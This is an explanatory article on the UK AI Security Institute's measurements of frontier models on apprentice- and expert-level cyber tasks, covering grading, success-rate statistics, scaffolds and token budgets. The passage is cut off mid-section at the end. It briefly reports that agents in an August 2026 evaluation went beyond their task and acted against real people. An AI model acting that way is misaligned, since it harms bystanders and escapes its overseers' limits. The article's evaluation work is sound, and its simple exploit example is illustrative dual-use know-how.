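# The UK AI Security Institute's measurements of AI success on apprentice- and expert-level cyber tasks

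## The institute, its cyber tests and the three claims

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the UK government. Since November 2023 it has tested frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, for abilities that affect national security and public safety, including breaking into computer systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, gave the first public overview of this work. Three of its findings concern cyber skill. The best models succeeded about half the time at tasks suited to a person early in a security career. For the first time, a model had completed tasks suited to a veteran. The length of cyber task that models could finish without help was doubling roughly every eight months.

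### The institute and its access to models

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of an earlier government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and was first called the AI Safety Institute. A founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the job of examining and testing new types of AI, so that regulation could later be based on knowledge of what the models can do. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, reported that critics at the time feared it would slow innovation or duplicate AI companies' own work.

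The AI Security Institute's website lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

The institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it will see new models before release. The report lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also says the institute relies on the companies'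 goodwill, and argues that its access has been under threat. Goodwill may not be enough either, since many of the companies are American and the US government may restrict testing. In October 2026 the White House reversed an earlier decision to block British officials from testing advanced US models, according to reports in The Telegraph cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

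In practice, the arrangement has given the institute considerable access. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing.

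For the tests behind the 2025 report, companies gave the institute access to model checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, through an API. This connection let the institute's software send text to a model and receive its replies while the model stayed on the company's computers. Some tests took place before public release, and some used a version with different safeguards from the public one, so a score can describe a model that ordinary customers didn't have.

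It is less clear how much the institute learns beyond that. According to the article in The Star, its researchers receive no information about how companies train and create their top models, but the institute says on its website that it has privileged access to the companies' "development approaches". The difference matters little for the cyber results, because the tests score only what a model does when given a task.

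### The December 2025 report

Before December 2025 the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency and public understanding as the reasons for sharing them more widely. Besides cyber, the report covers chemistry and biology, model safeguards, persuasion and several other subjects. It draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems and focuses on large language models released between 2022 and October 2025.

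In the report, the institute pooled its results to show broad trends and did not name the models or companies behind the scores. Its charts plot the best result so far, dated by the model's first release, so the line can rise or stay level but never fall. This is a fair way to show the frontier, but it does not show how an average model performs, and outsiders cannot check any score on the line against a known product.

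The institute also withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It has released Inspect Cyber, its framework for building and running cyber tests, as open-source software. Other researchers can use it to build similar tests, though they cannot rerun the withheld ones.

### What a cyber task involves

The real tasks are mostly secret, so this example is invented. Suppose a practice website stores shopping lists. A user who signs in sees a list at a web address ending in 42. The site checks that the visitor has signed in, but its programmer forgot to make it check whether the list belongs to that visitor.

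That omission is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owner did not intend. A user who changes 42 to 1 and gets the administrator's list has carried out an exploit, an action or piece of code that takes advantage of the flaw. The puzzle's designer has hidden a line of meaningless text in list 1, such as "green-kettle-58". This text is the flag, and whoever retrieves it has solved the puzzle. Security specialists call self-contained puzzles of this sort capture-the-flag tasks and hold competitions in them. The format is convenient for testing AI because a computer can mark the answer by checking whether the submitted text matches the flag.

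A language model by itself only produces text. To attempt the puzzle, it has to be set up as an agent, which takes many actions in sequence without a person directing each one. Software called a scaffold makes this possible by giving the model instructions and tools such as a command line, running each command the model writes, and feeding back the result for the next step. In the shopping-list puzzle, the model might request the page, find the number in the address, request list 1 and submit the hidden text. Harder puzzles take many more steps.

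Every turn uses tokens, the pieces of words in which developers measure text. The tester sets a token budget, which caps the total for each attempt. An agent that uses up its budget on approaches that don't work fails the attempt, even if it would have found the flag a little later.

The AI Security Institute measured how much the scaffold and token budget affect the score. Its researchers spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, revising the standing instructions, the command-line tool and the way the agent handled long tasks. They then compared the new scaffold with their previous best one, allowing up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The success rate on a development set of cyber tasks rose by 9.8 percentage points. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that the unoptimised scaffold needed. A success rate therefore depends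 on the scaffold and token budget as well as the model, and two figures for the same model may differ considerably.

Skill at such tasks is useful for defence as well as attack. A tester working for the owner of the shopping-list site would look for the missing check in the same way as an intruder, but would report it for the programmer to repair instead of using it to read other people's lists. The institute describes cyber capabilities as inherently dual-use. It says its tests, which include finding flaws in code, getting round cryptographic checks and developing malware (software made to do harm), can also inform defenders.

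Still, a model earns its point in a capture-the-flag task by getting in. The task doesn't test whether the model could have repaired the site, so the evidence for defensive usefulness is more indirect. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also saw a limit on repair, observing that AI that discovers new vulnerabilities can protect key services only where people can identify the affected systems and deploy fixes.

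### The three claims and their different wordings

The executive summary of the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains all three claims. The first is that "AI models can now complete apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time on average", up from "just over 10%" in early 2024. The second is that in 2025 the institute tested "the first model that could successfully complete expert-level tasks", which typically require a human practitioner to have over ten years of experience. The third is that the length of cyber tasks that models "can complete unassisted is doubling roughly every eight months", where length is the time a human expert would need. The glossary in the report's web edition defines an apprentice as having one to three years of professional security experience and an expert as having at least ten.

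The claims also appear, with slightly different wording each time, in the report's cyber chapter and in two texts that accompanied the report: the AI Security Institute's website summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

| Text | Starting point for apprentice-level tasks | Experience behind an expert-level task | Doubling of task length |
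|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, executive summary | just over 10%, early 2024 | over 10 years | roughly every eight months |
| AI Security Institute, main chapters | under 9%, late 2023 | more than 10 years | roughly eight months, as "an estimated upper bound" |
| AI Security Institute, website summary | 9%, late 2023 | over ten years | not given |
| UK government, press release | under 9%, 2023 | up to 10 years | roughly every eight months, for "some cyber tasks" |

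The two starting points are consistent. The highest success rate to date was just under 9% in late 2023, so it needed only a small rise to pass 10% early the next year. From either starting point, the rate grew about fivefold by the third quarter of 2025, which is the institute's date for the 50% figure.

The press release's "2023", with no month, is more likely to mislead. A reader who takes it to mean the start of the year will spread a rise of about 41 percentage points over more than two and a half years, or about 16 points a year. Counted from late 2023, the rise was closer to 24 points a year. The report's own dates are the ones to use for comparing speeds.

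The press release describes the expert level incorrectly. "Up to 10 years" of experience fits what the institute calls a practitioner, the level below expert, which covers three to ten years. The official texts also differ on whether a model completed one expert-level task or several. The executive summary refers to "tasks", while the press release mentions only one, and a note on one of the report's charts says the model completed "an expert-level task" in the second quarter of 2025. The claim is about a first occurrence, so a single task would make it true, and it does not include a success rate.

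The opening lines of the executive summary state the doubling claim less precisely, saying that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". The doubling refers to the length of task, which can keep doubling, whereas a success rate of 50% can double only once. Only the body of the report describes eight months as an "upper bound", meaning that the institute thought the true doubling time might be shorter and progress faster.

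### The institute's own warnings

The institute asks readers not to treat the report as a forecast. It says in its website summary that the trends are not guaranteed to continue, but it wants people to take seriously the possibility that they will. The government also said in the press release that the findings are not an assessment of real-world AI risks today.

The main reason for this caution is the setting. The AI Security Institute writes in the report's appendix that performance in controlled tests may not carry over to conditions where delays, costs and the difficulty of fitting a model into other systems matter. In the shopping-list puzzle, for example, the designer put a flaw in the site for someone to find, and no security team is watching. An intruder at a real company can't count on there being a flaw to find or on being unwatched.

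Other limitations in the same appendix have the opposite effect. The institute often could not fine-tune a model (train it further for the task). It did not give models as much computing power as they could have used during an attempt, and it did not always build a special scaffold. A determined attacker might do all three. The institute also tested updated checkpoints of some models from before 2025 but plotted them at their original release dates, which may make the early part of a curve look too high and the later rise too slow.

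The scores may well understate what the models could do on such puzzles with more effort behind them, and they may also overstate what the models would achieve against an organisation that defends itself. These possible errors don't cancel out, because they concern different tasks.

Newer models have overtaken the 2025 figures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert-level tasks, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). On 1 December 2026, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models with their cyber safeguards disabled had solved its hardest simulated network.

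## How tasks are graded and success rates calculated

The 50% figure for apprentice-level tasks is an average over a model's repeated attempts at each of a set of puzzles that security specialists judged to be apprentice-level. Its meaning depends on how the specialists graded the puzzles' difficulty and how the AI Security Institute (AISI) turned the attempts into a score.

### The four difficulty levels

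The AI Security Institute grades a task by the skill and experience a person would need to complete it. The glossary of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines four difficulty levels.

| Level | Skill and experience | People the institute has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, but some technical expertise | Data analysts, engineers |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years of professional security experience, with at least university-level security knowledge | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals |
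| Practitioner | 3–10 years of professional experience, or technical expertise in one specific area | Ransomware developers, analysts in security operations centres |
| Expert | At least 10 years of experience, with deep knowledge of several areas of attack and defence | Veterans of the field |

Even the lowest-level tasks require some technical background, so many ordinary computer users would fail them. The institute's scale also extends above "expert". US AISI and UK AISI (2024), a joint report by the institute and its American counterpart on OpenAI's o1 model, sets out a scale from zero, for no security skill, to six, with levels five and six representing the skills of moderately and well-resourced nation states. The suite had no tasks at those two levels, and the institutes thought it inherently difficult to build automated tests of work that takes so much sophistication and money. A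 perfect score on expert-level tasks would therefore not put a model on a par with a state's hacking team.

The institute defines the apprentice level inconsistently. A list of milestones near the front of the 2025 report gives apprentices less than one year of experience, while the glossary gives them one to three years. The glossary's range is probably the working definition, since the two institutes had already used it in 2024. A 50% success rate is more impressive if the tasks require one to three years of experience than if they require less than one.

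### How a task gets its level

The 2024 joint report gives the fullest account of the grading. The person who created each task, or adapted it from a public source, proposed a difficulty rating. A cybersecurity researcher at the UK institute then adjusted the ratings for consistency across the suite. For 15 tasks from CSAW, a public capture-the-flag competition, the reviewers could also consult human competitors' results. The other 32 tasks were private and had no such results, so their ratings depended more on judgement.

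The reviewers rated each task separately in every area of skill it tested. There were nine areas, including finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them, working across networks and planning an attack. In one task, the model had to break out of a chroot jail, which confines a program to part of the file system. The reviewers rated this task apprentice-level for exploitation and mastery of operating systems, but only non-expert level for network operations. The 2025 charts sort results by one overall level, which is easier to read but loses this detail.

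Tasks that combine several skills also make failures harder to interpret. A model may have enough networking skill and still fail the chroot task because it can't exploit the flaw, and this counts as a failure in every area the task covers. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged this bias and reduced it by including some tasks that test only one skill.

### What human experience captures and misses

Grading tasks by human skill level appeals to governments because it shows what people might be able to do with a model's help. If a model reliably solves apprentice-level tasks, someone without an apprentice's training may be able to get that level of help from it.

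How hard a task is for people is also a reasonable guide to how hard it is for models. For the joint report, the American institute tested five models on Cybench, a set of 40 competition puzzles that Stanford University researchers had compiled. Each puzzle had a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the competition. The models were more likely to solve puzzles that people had solved quickly, and none of them solved any of the 16 puzzles with first solve times over 75 minutes.

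The match was far from exact, though. One cryptography puzzle had taken the quickest team 42 minutes, and o1 solved it in all ten attempts. Another had taken 29 minutes, and no model solved it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the same pattern in the institute's own tasks, where models struggle with some that people do quickly but easily complete others that people find hard. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse engineering task, which involves working out what a program does without its original code. The institute thought a human expert could need about 12 hours.

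One likely reason is that years of experience build several kinds of ability at once. A security veteran knows obscure technical details and can judge when to abandon an approach that isn't working. A model may have learned the details in training but still use its whole budget on an approach that fails. Tasks that are hard for people mainly because of the details can therefore be easy for the model, while tasks that depend on judgement can be hard for it at any level.

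An apprentice-level score therefore doesn't show that a model has an apprentice's range of skills. US AISI and UK AISI also warned that the tasks might not reflect the real work of the people each level is named after.

### The tasks in the suite

By spring 2026 the institute's narrow task suite contained 95 self-contained cyber tasks across the four levels. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the advanced ones. These include reverse engineering, attacking cryptography, unpacking malware with disguised code, and writing exploits for memory flaws, which are errors in how a program handles data while it runs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also lists web exploitation, which would include the invented shopping-list puzzle.

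Before then, the suite had few hard tasks. In December 2024, most of its 47 tasks were at the two lower levels, and only two tested expert-level skills. With two tasks, one lucky solution can raise the success rate from 0% to 50%. Irregular describes the same shortage across the field in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, and says it built harder tests because models were passing most of the existing ones.

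Adding tasks to the suite makes success rates harder to compare over time. The 2024 suite had 13 apprentice-level tasks, so each accounted for nearly 8 percentage points of the success rate. If the institute adds several easy or hard tasks to such a small group, the average success rate can change even though no model has.

A model's training data may also include the solution to a puzzle, since competitors often publish their solutions. Solving that puzzle would then show memory more than skill. The institute uses private tasks partly to reduce this risk, and keeps some public ones because the competition results help it judge their difficulty.

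The suite also leaves out much of what attackers do. In the 2024 exercise, no automated task tested knowledge of critical national infrastructure or social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Only two tasks involved malicious code. AISI wrote in 2026 that the narrow suite still covered only some of the capabilities relevant to real attacks.

### Building and marking a task

The institute builds its tasks in its open-source framework, Inspect Cyber, which saves researchers from rewriting the same set-up code for every test. According to AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, a task needs two configuration files, one for the evaluation and one for the infrastructure it runs on. For the shopping-list puzzle, the infrastructure file might describe the faulty website and the machine the agent works from, and the evaluation file might contain the instructions and the flag. A researcher could then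 produce variants of the puzzle, such as one with a hint and one with no hint, without changing the website.

Inspect Cyber also helps researchers check that a task is solvable. In AISI's *Cybench*, a version of the Stanford puzzles for the institute's software, a researcher can run a stored solution in place of an AI model. If the stored solution doesn't retrieve the flag, something is wrong with the puzzle. A practice website that fails to load, for example, would give every model a score of zero, whatever its skill. The American institute had to fix bugs in some of the Cybench puzzles before it used them. The check does not reveal shortcuts that lead to the flag without the skill the designer wanted to test. Someone has to read through the attempts to find those.

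A model starts each attempt with very little information. A typical prompt in 2024 gave the address where the flag was hidden and asked whether the model could find it. The model worked in an isolated copy of Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. It could run commands, write short programs, edit files and take apart compiled software until it submitted an answer or reached its limit.

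Marking is all or nothing. In a harmless public example from AISI's *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, the agent has to find three user accounts on a machine, some of which may be hidden or deleted, and submit their names in alphabetical order. An agent that finds only two accounts fails, just like an agent that finds none.

Matching text against a flag takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute. For written answers in chemistry and biology, the institute uses language models as graders, and it then has to check their grading. However, a single flag doesn't show how close a failed attempt came. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests giving partial points or dividing hard tasks into stages, so that testers can see a model's progress before it completes a whole task.

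### From attempts to a percentage

For the 2025 report, each model normally attempted each task ten times. Repetition is necessary because a model's output is partly random, so it may find the right approach in one attempt and miss it in the next.

The AI Security Institute calculated a success rate for each task, so three successes in ten attempts gave 0.3. The success rate on the charts is the mean of these rates over all the tasks at one difficulty level.

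The institute also calculated a standard error, which indicates how far the mean might be from the one a much larger collection of similar tasks would give:

standard error = *s* / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of tasks, and *s* is the standard deviation of the task success rates, which measures how widely they spread around their mean. The formula does not include the number of attempts, so the institute treats ten attempts at each of 20 tasks as 20 observations rather than 200. This is a sensible precaution, because ten attempts at one task reveal much less about a model's general skill than single attempts at ten different tasks.

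The formula still assumes that the tasks are independent. If five of them depend on the same trick, a model that knows the trick will probably solve all five, so the true uncertainty will be larger than the standard error. The formula also leaves out any change a different scaffold would make to the results.

The success rates charted in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* are based on ten attempts per task for older models and five for GPT-5 and its successors. With five attempts, a task's success rate can only be a multiple of 20% and is more affected by chance.

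### Two models with the same average

Models with the same mean success rate can differ in how consistently they solve each task. Suppose two models each attempt 20 tasks, with ten attempts at each task. The first model solves ten of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the other ten. The second solves every task on five of its ten attempts. Both models succeed in 100 of 200 attempts, a mean success rate of 50%.

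The two models have very different standard errors. The all-or-nothing model has a success rate of 1 on ten tasks and 0 on the other ten. Every rate is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the standard error is 0.5 / √20, or about 11 percentage points. The coin-flip model has a success rate of 0.5 on every task, so its standard deviation and standard error are both zero.

A standard error of zero means only that the model did equally well on all 20 tasks, not that the score is certain. In practice, a model with a true one-in-two chance on every task would, by luck, solve some of them four times and others six or seven times, which would typically produce a standard error of about 3.5 points.

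The models also differ in cost. Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The table assumes $10 per attempt, roughly the average for the largest-budget runs in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

| | All-or-nothing model | Coin-flip model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Standard error | About 11 points | 0 |
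| Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Cost per success at $10 an attempt | $10 on ten tasks; no success on the others | $20 on every task |

If the tasks stood for weaknesses in a real network, the all-or-nothing model could never exploit half of them, however often an attacker ran it. A defender who knew which half could concentrate on the rest. The coin-flip model could eventually exploit any of them if the attacker kept trying, since the chance that ten independent attempts on the same weakness all fail is 1 in 1,024.

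The coin-flip model would be less dangerous where a failed attempt raises an alarm, because it fails half of its first attempts. If an attack required five successful steps in a row without retries, the coin-flip model would complete it only about 3% of the time. The all-or-nothing model would complete it every time if it could do all five steps, and never otherwise.

To tell such cases apart, testers can also report the share of tasks a model solves at least once in a fixed number of attempts. They call this pass@10 for ten attempts, while pass@1 is the ordinary average. The all-or-nothing model would have a pass@10 of 50%, and the coin-flip model would have almost 100%.

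Real models fall somewhere in between. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5 gives the institute's expert-level results as 66.7% for pass@1 and 90.5% for pass@5. The pass@1 figure is slightly lower than the 71.4% average that The Decoder quotes from the institute. The results fit a set of 21 tasks, 19 of which the model solved at least once. If so, it succeeded in roughly three out of four attempts on those 19. An attacker who can try several times would therefore solve more tasks with this model than its average success rate suggests.

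OpenAI gives a margin of error of 12.9 points either side of the 90.5%, which matches a 95% interval for 21 tasks, or about two standard errors. The error bars in the institute's 2025 report show one standard error, so they are about half as wide for the same amount of uncertainty.

Comparing a pass@10 score with an average success rate can hide progress. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI reported a best apprentice-level result of 46%, but that was a pass@10 score. UK AISI dates the first average success rates above 20% on apprentice-level tasks to the same quarter. Comparing the 46% with the 50% average from late 2025 would wrongly suggest that models had barely improved.

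### Reading the record line

The published line follows the best score so far, which gives it a slight upward bias. Suppose ten equally capable models each have a true success rate of 45% on the 20 tasks, and luck typically moves a measured score by about 3.5 points. The highest of the ten scores would probably be around 50%, and the line would show that score. This bias is small compared with the rise from 9% to 50% at apprentice level, but it matters for a step of a few points. The institute warns against reading much into small differences.

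The error bars can also make a real improvement look doubtful. If a successor to the all-or-nothing model solved the same ten tasks and two more, the two models would score 50% and 60%, each with a standard error of about 11 points. Their error bars would overlap, even though the successor did at least as well on every task. Because both models attempted the same tasks, they share much of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and a task-by-task comparison would remove that shared part. Whether the successor would also do better on other tasks is less certain, since it did better on only two of these.

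### The scaffold experiment

A score also depends on the scaffold, the software around the model. In the AI Security Institute's two-week experiment, improving the scaffold alone raised one model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points and sharply cut the tokens it needed. As part of this work, the researchers added attack patterns from CAPEC, a public catalogue of common attack methods, to the model's instructions. They gave the new scaffold 15 attempts per task and the old one 10.

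The best apprentice-level score rose by about 41 points in the two years to late 2025. The scaffold work produced a gain nearly a quarter as large without changing the model, though the comparison is rough because the mix of tasks was different.

The institute is not clear about which tasks it used to measure the gain. In the main text, it reports the improvement on the development set, a group of tasks for tuning and practice, but in the chart's caption it refers to its cyber task set and describes the development set as separate. Researchers who tune an agent on certain tasks may make changes that help only with those tasks, so they will probably overestimate the gain if they measure it on the same ones. AISI's *Early lessons* describes keeping tuning tasks and test tasks apart for this reason.

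The result also comes from a single model, and others might gain more or less. The institute found a similar effect on SWE-bench, a public test in which models repair software. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds improved the average success rate on that test by almost 40% over a basic scaffold. The gap later showed signs of closing. The institute couldn't tell whether newer models needed elaborate scaffolds less, the test had become too easy to show a difference, or scaffold developers hadn't yet caught up with the latest models.

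### Why scores may understate ability

If two weeks of tuning can add nearly 10 points, a published score is closer to a lower bound on a model's ability than an upper bound. A larger token budget can raise the score further. When AISI and Irregular tested recent models with much larger budgets than usual, the models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The institute gave the agents a tool that condensed the history of an attempt, so they could keep track of more of it and make use of the extra tokens.

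In these tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The institute gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. Even at the 50-million limit, every attempt cost less than $60, so a criminal group could easily afford a larger budget than the standard test allows. The institute cautioned that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that it could not fully separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model.

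Refusals can also lower a score. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses to attack a practice website won't retrieve the flag. The institute therefore asks for versions with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI supplied one for the tests of GPT-5.5. An attacker who bypasses the restrictions on a public model would also face fewer refusals.

### Why the institute keeps a fixed set-up

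To track progress from one model to the next, AISI keeps to a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. A purpose-built scaffold and a much larger token budget would reveal more about each model's limits, but a higher score might then come from the better software or the extra tokens. The token limit also keeps success rates low enough for AISI to calculate time horizons.

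US AISI and UK AISI noted in 2024 that the same scaffold might work better with one model than another for reasons unrelated to the models' underlying ability. The early version of o1 they tested had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so both institutes had to adapt their agents to it. Without these changes, the tests would have measured those faults along with the model's security skills.

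The token limit probably also makes progress look slower than it would with a larger budget. Recent models benefit more than older ones from extra tokens, so limiting every model to 2.5 million tokens lowers the recent models' scores more.

AISI also varies the token limit between published scores. In its April 2026 charts, it allowed 2.5 million tokens for tasks at the two lower levels and 50 million for practitioner- and expert-level tasks. The gap between a model's apprentice-level and expert-level scores in those charts therefore reflects the different limits as well as the difference in difficulty. The gap is probably smaller than it would be under a single limit, because the expert-level tasks had the higher one.

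Test conditions changed again in autumn 2026. In August the institute had reported that agents in a cyber evaluation went beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), introduced live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access before resuming most of its testing. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Where a task is easier with that access, a model tested under the new controls may score lower than it would have before August.

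## The rise on apprentice-level tasks and the first expert-level successes

In late 2023, the best AI models succeeded in fewer than one in ten attempts at apprentice-level cyber tasks. By spring 2026, they succeeded in more than eight in ten. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later the best ones succeeded in about seven in ten attempts. The apprentice-level scores show the speed of progress more reliably because the institute kept test conditions nearly constant at that level, while at expert level it changed the token limit and many of the tasks.

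### Apprentice-level scores from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Apprentice-level success rate of leading models |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | under 9% |
| Early 2024 | just over 10% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | above 20% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 50% |
| April 2026 | about 85% |

The figures up to 2025 come from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The April 2026 figure is for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives it as an approximate value from the institute's chart. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were in the same top group. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February, so models had probably reached about this level two months before Mythos Preview.

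The best score rose faster over time. It grew by about 11 points in the year to the end of 2024, by about 30 in the next nine months, and by about 35 in roughly the six months after that.

These scores are fairly comparable because AISI allowed every model 2.5 million tokens per attempt in the tests behind its April 2026 chart of the two lower levels. The chart begins with models from November 2022, a year before the institute started testing, so it must have tested the oldest ones retrospectively.

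However, the suite grew from 13 apprentice-level tasks in December 2024 to at least 25 by July 2026. If the institute kept the original 13 and added 12 that a leading model always solved, the model would still need a success rate of about 71% on the original 13 to average 85% over all 25. Easy additions could therefore explain part of the rise since 2024, but not most of it. They are also unlikely, since the institute was trying to make its tests harder.

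### What 50% meant in 2025

A 50% success rate meant that a leading model working alone retrieved the flag in half of its attempts at puzzles suited to someone with one to three years of security experience. The level describes the experience a person would need to complete a task, not how often people with that experience succeed, so the rate does not mean the model was half as good as such a person. Someone who has spent two years testing websites might solve every web puzzle but fail every cryptography one, and would also score well below 100%.

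For users, the number of attempts per success may be more informative than the success rate. Across the whole set of tasks, the best models made about 11 attempts per success in late 2023, two in 2025 and 1.2 in April 2026. By this measure, most of the practical gain came by 2025, although the success rate rose nearly as much afterwards as it had before.

A person with no security training could therefore have given a leading 2025 model an apprentice-level puzzle and had a fair chance of getting a solution within a few attempts, unless it was a puzzle the model could never solve.

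### Saturation of the basic tasks

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer show which is better. The Decoder reported from the institute's spring 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.5 that every current frontier model had fully solved the basic tasks since at least February. The basic tasks are probably those at the two lower levels, since the institute's advanced tasks are at the practitioner and expert levels.

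This is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's April scores, which were about 95% on technical non-expert tasks and 85% on apprentice-level ones. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the attempts behind those scores were capped at 2.5 million tokens. AISI wrote in May that success rates across its narrow suite are much higher without the cap. If the cap is the reason, Mythos Preview could have solved most of the tasks it missed with more tokens.

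The practitioner level was also close to saturation. With 50 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview scored about 93% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%. Of the four levels, only the expert level still left room for a better model to score much higher.

### The first expert-level success

In the 2025 report, the AI Security Institute described "the first-ever model that was able to complete any expert-level tasks". Because of the word "any", a model meets this description if it solves one task once, even if it fails every other attempt. Elsewhere in the report, the institute is suitably cautious, writing that AI systems are "just beginning" to complete such tasks.

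The report's list of milestones marks when models began to succeed occasionally at each level. It states that models started completing expert-level tasks in 2025, "up from apprentice-level" in 2023. This could be misread to mean that models had mastered apprentice-level tasks by 2023, when they still failed them more than 90% of the time.

In its April 2026 post on Mythos Preview, AISI gave a more exact date, describing expert-level tasks as ones "which no model could complete before April 2025". This agrees with the note on the 2025 chart that places the first success in the second quarter of that year. April may be when the company released the model, since AISI dates its charts by release, and the test could have taken place earlier or later.

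Neither the 2025 report nor the April 2026 post names the model that achieved the first expert-level success. The report omits all model names, and the post's expert-level chart covers only models released since August 2025, so it doesn't include that model.

A model with very little skill at expert-level tasks can still achieve a first success. The suite had two expert-level tasks in December 2024, and a later version that the institute uses for historical comparisons has eight. A model that tries each of the eight tasks ten times makes 80 attempts. If it had only a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it would have a 55% chance of at least one success, and its average score would probably be between 1% and 3%. The institute had also been testing models since November 2023, so there had been many chances for a rare success.

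Still, a flag is a string of text with no pattern, so the model could not have guessed it. Unless the model found a shortcut that the task's designer had overlooked, it must have worked out every step of a solution at least once. But that was no reason to expect it to solve the next expert-level task.

### Expert-level scores in spring 2026

A year later, success had gone from occasional to frequent. The institute's evaluation of GPT-5.5 gave average expert-level success rates for four models, and Digital Watch and The Decoder both reported them. All four percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each, or 105 attempts per model. The last column shows the number of successes for each model, assuming 105 attempts.

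| Model | Average success rate on expert-level tasks | Successes in 105 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 |

GPT-5.5 leads Mythos Preview by 2.8 points, or three successful attempts. With 21 tasks, the standard error on each score could be as large as 10 or 11 points, so neither this gap nor the 3.8-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 is enough to establish which model is better.

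The gap of at least 16 points between the top two models and the others is more likely to be real, because it is larger than the standard error of any single score and all four models faced the same kind of tasks. Another reason is that only GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network at that point.

Even the best model failed in 30 of its 105 attempts. Task length does not seem to be the main reason. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 solved five of the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt, with only 2.5 million tokens, although each would take a human expert more than eight hours. Some of the expert-level tasks it failed must therefore be shorter and difficult for another reason, such as an obscure technique or a misleading first clue.

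### Two scores for the same model

Mythos Preview has two published expert-level scores, 73% in AISI's April post and 68.6% in the evaluation of GPT-5.5 a few weeks later. If both scores came from the same 21 tasks, they differ by five successful attempts.

Mythos Preview's later score is lower than GPT-5.5's, but its earlier score is higher. GPT-5.5 also has two scores, because OpenAI's documentation lists the institute's result as 66.7% (70 successes in 105 attempts). Each model's two scores are about five points apart, which gives a rough idea of how much a result can vary between published figures.

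None of The Decoder, Digital Watch or AISI's May post on time horizons explains the lower score for Mythos Preview. AISI may have repeated the test and got a slightly lower result by chance, or it may have changed a few tasks. AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview after the April post, but that version is an unlikely cause because AISI found that it performed better on cyber tests.

### Comparing expert-level scores from 2025 and 2026

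Some of the rise in expert-level success, from almost none in the 2025 results to 70% in the 2026 results, comes from changes in the test.

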